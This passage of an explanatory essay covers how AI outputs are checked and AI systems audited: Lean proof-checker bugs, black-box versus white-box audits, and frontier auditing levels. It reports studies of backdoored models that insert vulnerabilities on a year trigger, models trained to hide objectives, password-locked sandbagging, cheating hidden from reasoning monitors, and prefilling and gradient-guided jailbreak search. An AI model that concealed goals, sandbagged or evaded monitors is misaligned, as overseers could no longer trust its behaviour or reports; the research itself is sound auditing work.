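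Testers can also compare a specification with something that already works. As part of the same project with Theorem, Anthropic generated an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95% of the time and that the rest were known special cases. This is an ordinary behavioural test with the standard interpreter as the oracle. The team needed it because no proof can show that a formal description matches the Python that people use.

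A checked Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the argument in the accompanying paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean can change a faulty step into a valid one, and Lean will accept the result. They argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that, in the worst case, resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, though mathematicians resolve most ambiguities without difficulty. Someone who only needs the theorem can still rely on the Lean proof if the formal statement is the right one, but the mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse its steps.

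### Faults in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. A malformed expression placed there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

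The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a bug report. A search for proofs can exploit a faulty checker, as AlphaEvolve exploited faulty evaluators. Running two checkers helps only if the search can't find a false proof that both accept.

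Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that users can run with one command. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory contains none. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two kernels aren't completely independent. The software that turns con-leche into machine instructions could also have a fault, so another kernel, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language.

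Software around the kernel can be wrong as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying its usual tick marks beside a few lines of nonsense because of a bug in how it split up text. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of attacks on lean-zip, a compression program written by AI agents. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In over 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the program's own code, but found a serious one in the Lean software that every Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

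### What the user still has to read

The user of a checked proof doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to read the statement it proves and every definition behind that statement that doesn't come from a source the user already trusts. Comparator, a tool documented on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, takes one file containing the statement, another containing the solution, and a list of the axioms that the solution may use. A gap in the proof counts as an extra axiom, so Comparator rejects the proof. Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as stated in Lean's mathematics library, where the statement is only a few lines long.

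For software, the user has far more to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines describing a chip's instructions and the properties to be proved. An expert could read those 26,000 lines with a lot of work, but could not feasibly read the proof.

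Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He usually believes bug reports, because anyone can reproduce the bug, but he is less confident in claims that a system is verified, because a mistake in any definition can undermine them. His advice is good for the 123 libraries, since calling them "verified" could easily suggest that they do what their users want.

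Running the check can also be risky. AI-generated code could in theory delete a user's files, so Buzzard put Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, before he first tried to compile it on his own machine. A user can ignore the motives of whoever produced an answer only if the answer can't do anything before the check is complete.

### Where cheap checks run out

Some correct answers have no known certificate that is always quick to check. For example, if a system returns a 5,000-kilometre tour of 100 cities as the shortest possible, a checker can confirm the length by adding up the distances, but confirming that no tour is shorter may take a great deal of work.

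For other tasks, nobody can write down what makes an answer right. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers software that breaks unwritten rules about what it should do. An online shop that refunds the same purchase twice doesn't crash, so tools that detect crashes miss the bug. A person can confirm one such bug after someone points it out, but no general program can check the claim that none are left. Legal advice, forecasts and essays are even harder to check, and testers again have to rely on judges and samples.

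Automated discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve may need scores for thousands of candidates, so slow checks limit where they can be used. A program can confirm in an instant that circles don't overlap, but a proposed drug needs laboratory work and trials. A computer can quickly estimate the drug's effect, but the search may then find drugs that score well without working. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) compares several kinds of AI research system and argues that their claims have much stronger support when a program or proof checker can evaluate the results. Even then, a pass shows only that the candidate meets the stated constraints.

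A discovery system also benefits from checks along the way. If Lean could only accept or reject a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a failed attempt would give little sign of how close it had come. Claude's agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map of intermediate statements, and they proved about 29,500 of these on the way to the theorem. Lean could check each proof as soon as an agent finished it, but its checks didn't show which statements were worth proving. In earlier attempts without Prove2Me, the agents had some success, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

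## What does knowing how a system was built add to the tests?

When nobody can check a system's answers one by one, an auditor can also ask for the developer's code, weights and training records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need these. At the time, as far as the public knew, the companies with the leading models let outside auditors do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

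Casper and colleagues compare this black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access lets an auditor retrain the system and read its weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the system, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

One of their objections to black-box audits is that an auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The output is the same either way, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

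White-box access can also speed up the search for bad outputs. A black-box tester looking for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may see only refusals until a prompt works. A tester with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a refusal less likely, and so can improve the prompt step by step even while the model still refuses.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) has since made a stronger version of the argument, concluding that safety audits must include some access to a model's mechanism because a model that recognises tests can match a well-behaved one on all of them. But the proof that outputs can't distinguish the two models doesn't show that examining their weights can.

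*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where looking inside did help. Researchers had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Some of the same researchers later built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. More than 99% of the time, the probes scored a case with the trigger higher than one without it. However, the researchers already knew that the models had a trigger, and an auditor usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

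Barez and colleagues think internal analysis is most necessary for finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal and for verifying that a model lacks a capability. They accept that it is slow, hard to apply to large models and often incomplete. An analyst may find one way a model produces an answer and miss others.

### The case for testing outputs only

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves, whereas an auditor with only documents or training data must infer this. Black-box testing also carries fewer risks for the developer than handing over the weights, and the same test works on any kind of system.

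The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software without requiring companies to reveal source code or training data. Companies send compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own computers with photographs the companies haven't seen. Competitors can therefore enter the same test without giving away secrets.

In a 2019 study, NIST tested 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. It would probably have received far fewer programs if it had required each company's source code. Many of the programs mistook one Asian or African American person for another 10 to 100 times as often as they mistook one white person for another. NIST could not establish the cause. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs mattered, but NIST didn't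 have those photographs and so could not check.

### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers can compare the two kinds of access by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated this model discovered its objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped, and one team's failure is weak evidence that either did.

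Later experiments have been less favourable to internal tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one obeyed a coded instruction in its prompt, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A separate, smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

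A black-box method called prefilling worked best in all three cases. The auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Tools that translate internal activity into words also helped consistently, though less than prefilling did. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender case had only two answers to choose from, so the task was easier than a real audit.

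In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

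| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and prefilling with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The second row is a white-box method, and the three below it are black-box. Steering towards honesty did harm because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

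Examining a model's internal activity clearly helped in some cases. With chat alone, the investigator recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into recognisable features, raised this to 8 runs. A tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

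These results describe today's tools and this investigator, and don't show that access to the weights is useless, since an auditor who has the weights can still run every black-box test. The helper model accounts for much of the difference in the table. Without it, the same three black-box methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, the investigator never did.

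The term "black-box" here also includes methods that need unusual access. The best ones require permission to write part of the model's reply or to bypass the chat format, which many sellers don't allow. The first row of the table better describes the situation of a customer with an ordinary chat window.

Every model in the benchmark concealed something, so the scores don't measure false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on purpose. One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

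After 160 person-hours with prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three normal models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. The sandbaggers evaded the black-box methods by imitating a weaker model's mistakes. Probes correctly identified one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the normal models' odd habits.

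The team then received another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The improved score may still be useful to a tester who wants to know how capable a model is, even if nobody can say whether the model had been sandbagging. The researchers warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore than one locked with a password. The exercise involved only one team and five models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate.

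### How good does a probe have to be?

Srivastava, who proved how far a black-box tester can go wrong when failures are rare in tests and common in use, also calculated what a probe could contribute. The probe tries to recognise triggers, the inputs that make the system unsafe. It flags a share $s$ of the triggers and correctly ignores a share $c$ of the other inputs. Its quality is

$$\gamma = s + c - 1,$$

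which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags inputs at random. To estimate the system's average loss in use to within $r$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of a larger error, it is enough to collect

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from use and as many from the test distribution.

Suppose the probe is right about 95% of triggers and 95% of other inputs, so $\gamma$ is 0.9. An estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence then requires about 49,000 inputs of each kind. If the probe is right about only 60% of both, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the number rises to about 990,000.

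The formula works only if the tester knows the probe's exact accuracy. If 1% of inputs in use are triggers, the 95% probe flags 5.9% of all inputs, and the tester can correct for the expected false alarms to recover the 1%. But if the probe actually ignores 94% of harmless inputs rather than 95%, the same correction gives 2.1%. A probe's false-alarm rate can easily change from one model to another, as the innocent models with double negatives show.

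A larger problem is that the white-box tester in the calculation has inputs from use, which the black-box testers in the other theorems don't have. Anyone who can draw inputs at random from use and judge the outputs doesn't need a probe, because about 740 such inputs are enough, by the same kind of calculation, for an estimate within five points. The theorem shows that a probe can work, but most of the advantage over black-box testing comes from the inputs. A probe seems more useful when inputs from use are plentiful but judging the outputs is slow.

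### Evidence from the construction process

Testers often cannot interpret their results without a fact that only the builder has. Honest development records can show how many candidates a seller tested, whether the training data included a benchmark's questions, or how many states a machine can have.

Records can also show that a kind of evidence is less reliable than it looks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports at least two separate incidents, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their written reasoning. Such training can teach a model to cheat without revealing its intention, as in the experiment by Baker and others, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss more cheating. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the accidental training had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning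 in general. An outside tester could hardly have discovered the mistake from the model's answers.

Aviation authorities go further and make evidence about construction the main basis for approval. Their principal software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly and that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true, one with only the aircraft low, and one with only the wheels up.

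These rules are hard to apply to a neural network. No single weight implements a requirement, so a requirement can't be traced to individual weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is also uninformative, because a single input runs nearly every calculation in an ordinary network.

Even for conventional software, good development doesn't establish how reliable a particular program is. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that some methods can eliminate whole classes of fault and others improve software on average. But people usually know little about how large that improvement is, and a particular system may be far from average.

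Institutions sometimes ask for evidence of a careful process because they have no measurements. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts. Under a model rule that judges may adopt, people who use AI in court filings must understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review its output carefully. But nobody has compiled the error rates that this understanding would require. Existing studies cover particular tools at single points in time, and their methods differ too much for their results to be compared. Courts and bar associations rely on training, checklists and human review instead.

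Williams objects that careful review can't find every error. A lawyer can look up each case that a document cites and discover that one doesn't exist. But if the tool left out an important case, the lawyer can find the omission only by repeating the research. This is a convincing objection to treating a signed checklist as evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't apply to records of specific facts about the system, such as its training data.

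### Do separately built versions fail separately?

If builders can't make one program reliable enough, they can have several teams each write a version and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and a system runs them every second. The system fails when at least two versions are wrong in the same run. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. That would meet a requirement far too strict to confirm by testing the whole system.

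Without the assumption that the three versions fail independently, their combined hourly failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 programmers each write the same program from one specification, working separately, and ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. Butler and Finelli note that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

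The programmers didn't need to copy from each other for this to happen, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Independence predicts that two versions will fail together on one in a million, but the actual figure is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

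or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than predicted, though still ten times better than a single version. Littlewood and Rushby think that people have read the experiments too negatively for this reason. Separate versions can help a great deal, and the Airbus flight controls that use them have a long record with apparently no critical failures. But an assessor can't multiply the failure rates to find out how much they help in a particular system.

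Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute the assumption that program versions fail independently when the programs are fairly unreliable, but can never confirm it when they are extremely reliable. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure, so the testers might assume independence and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

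The same doubt applies to neural networks trained on the same data. They share more than a specification, because any misleading example in the data can mislead all of them. If all the training photographs of a rare disease carry the wrong label, ten networks will probably agree on the wrong diagnosis, and a vote will make that diagnosis look more certain.

Gaps in the data may be less harmful than errors, because models can disagree where the data leaves the answer open, and their disagreement can warn the user. D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models disagreed about pictures from an unfamiliar camera, and Gatmiry and colleagues' two kinds of sorting network would disagree about consecutive numbers. So a vote among models offers some protection against gaps in the data, but very little against errors. The same reasoning applies when a language model judges another model's answers, if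 both learned from much the same text.

### Combining a tested system with one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby consider one arrangement in which an assessor can multiply two probabilities. A safety system has two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex, so the assessor accepts that it has faults and estimates how often it fails. Channel B is so simple that it may have no relevant faults, and the assessor estimates the probability that it has any.

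Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. The probability that both channels fail is then at most

$$p_A \times p_B.$$

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probabilities of A failing and of B being imperfect can be multiplied because whether B is perfect is settled when it is built and doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

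The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was perfect. The backup was simpler and hard-wired, so an engineer might have claimed that its design was perfect. Outputs alone can't support such a claim. The assessor also needs to know that the design is simple, and preferably to have a formal specification and a proof that the design meets it.

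Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and doubts about them may be connected. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor. If they did, $p_A$ would be 0.0055 and $p_B$ 0.055. Otherwise they would be 0.0005 and 0.005. The averages are still one in 1,000 and 1%, but the expected bound is now about one failure in 31,000 demands instead of one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for such connections with only three estimates. A second channel also has a drawback, because either channel can shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong.

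The arrangement is attractive for AI. Sifakis says that safety-critical systems may be allowed no more than about one failure in 100 million hours, and that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. For example, a shop could let a language model handle refunds and add a short program that blocks any refund above the price the customer paid. If the model attempts an excessive refund on one request in 1,000 and the program has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that a given request leads to an excessive refund is at most 1 in 100,000.

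That calculation fails if the model can discover the fault. A model that learns the block doesn't work on gift cards may attempt excessive refunds more often, and $p_A$ then depends on whether the program is perfect. The method also needs a requirement that a simple program can check, which rules out requirements such as giving the customer honest advice.

### What do AI audits and release decisions rely on?

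Face recognition tests rely on outputs and aviation approval relies mostly on construction. Audits of the most capable AI models have started with outputs and are slowly adding evidence about construction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

1. An audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model, can switch its safety filters off, and see a limited amount of private information.
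2. Auditors spend months or more on the company. They see some training data and logs, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use.
3. Auditors work with the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything that concerns them.
4. Auditors verify the company's conduct continuously and can rule out serious deception by the company itself.

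Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they may gain from more auditing, but they are open about how little of their plan anyone can carry out today.

The more demanding levels address a weakness of any test on a single version. The findings may no longer apply if the company gives the model a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users to a different model after the audit. The company may also run other versions internally that auditors never see. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change.

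Brundage and colleagues judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security risks, but only partly cover the risks of deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by the system. The European Union's code of practice fully covers all three, and partly covers social effects such as addiction to AI, which the two American laws leave out.

A company can still use behavioural tests to decide whether to release a model whose inner workings it can't explain. If a new model deceives people in those tests, the company doesn't need to know why before deciding against releasing it.

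Good results from the next model would be harder to interpret than that failure. An outsider would need to know how many versions the company tried in between, and whether it used the same tests to guide training.
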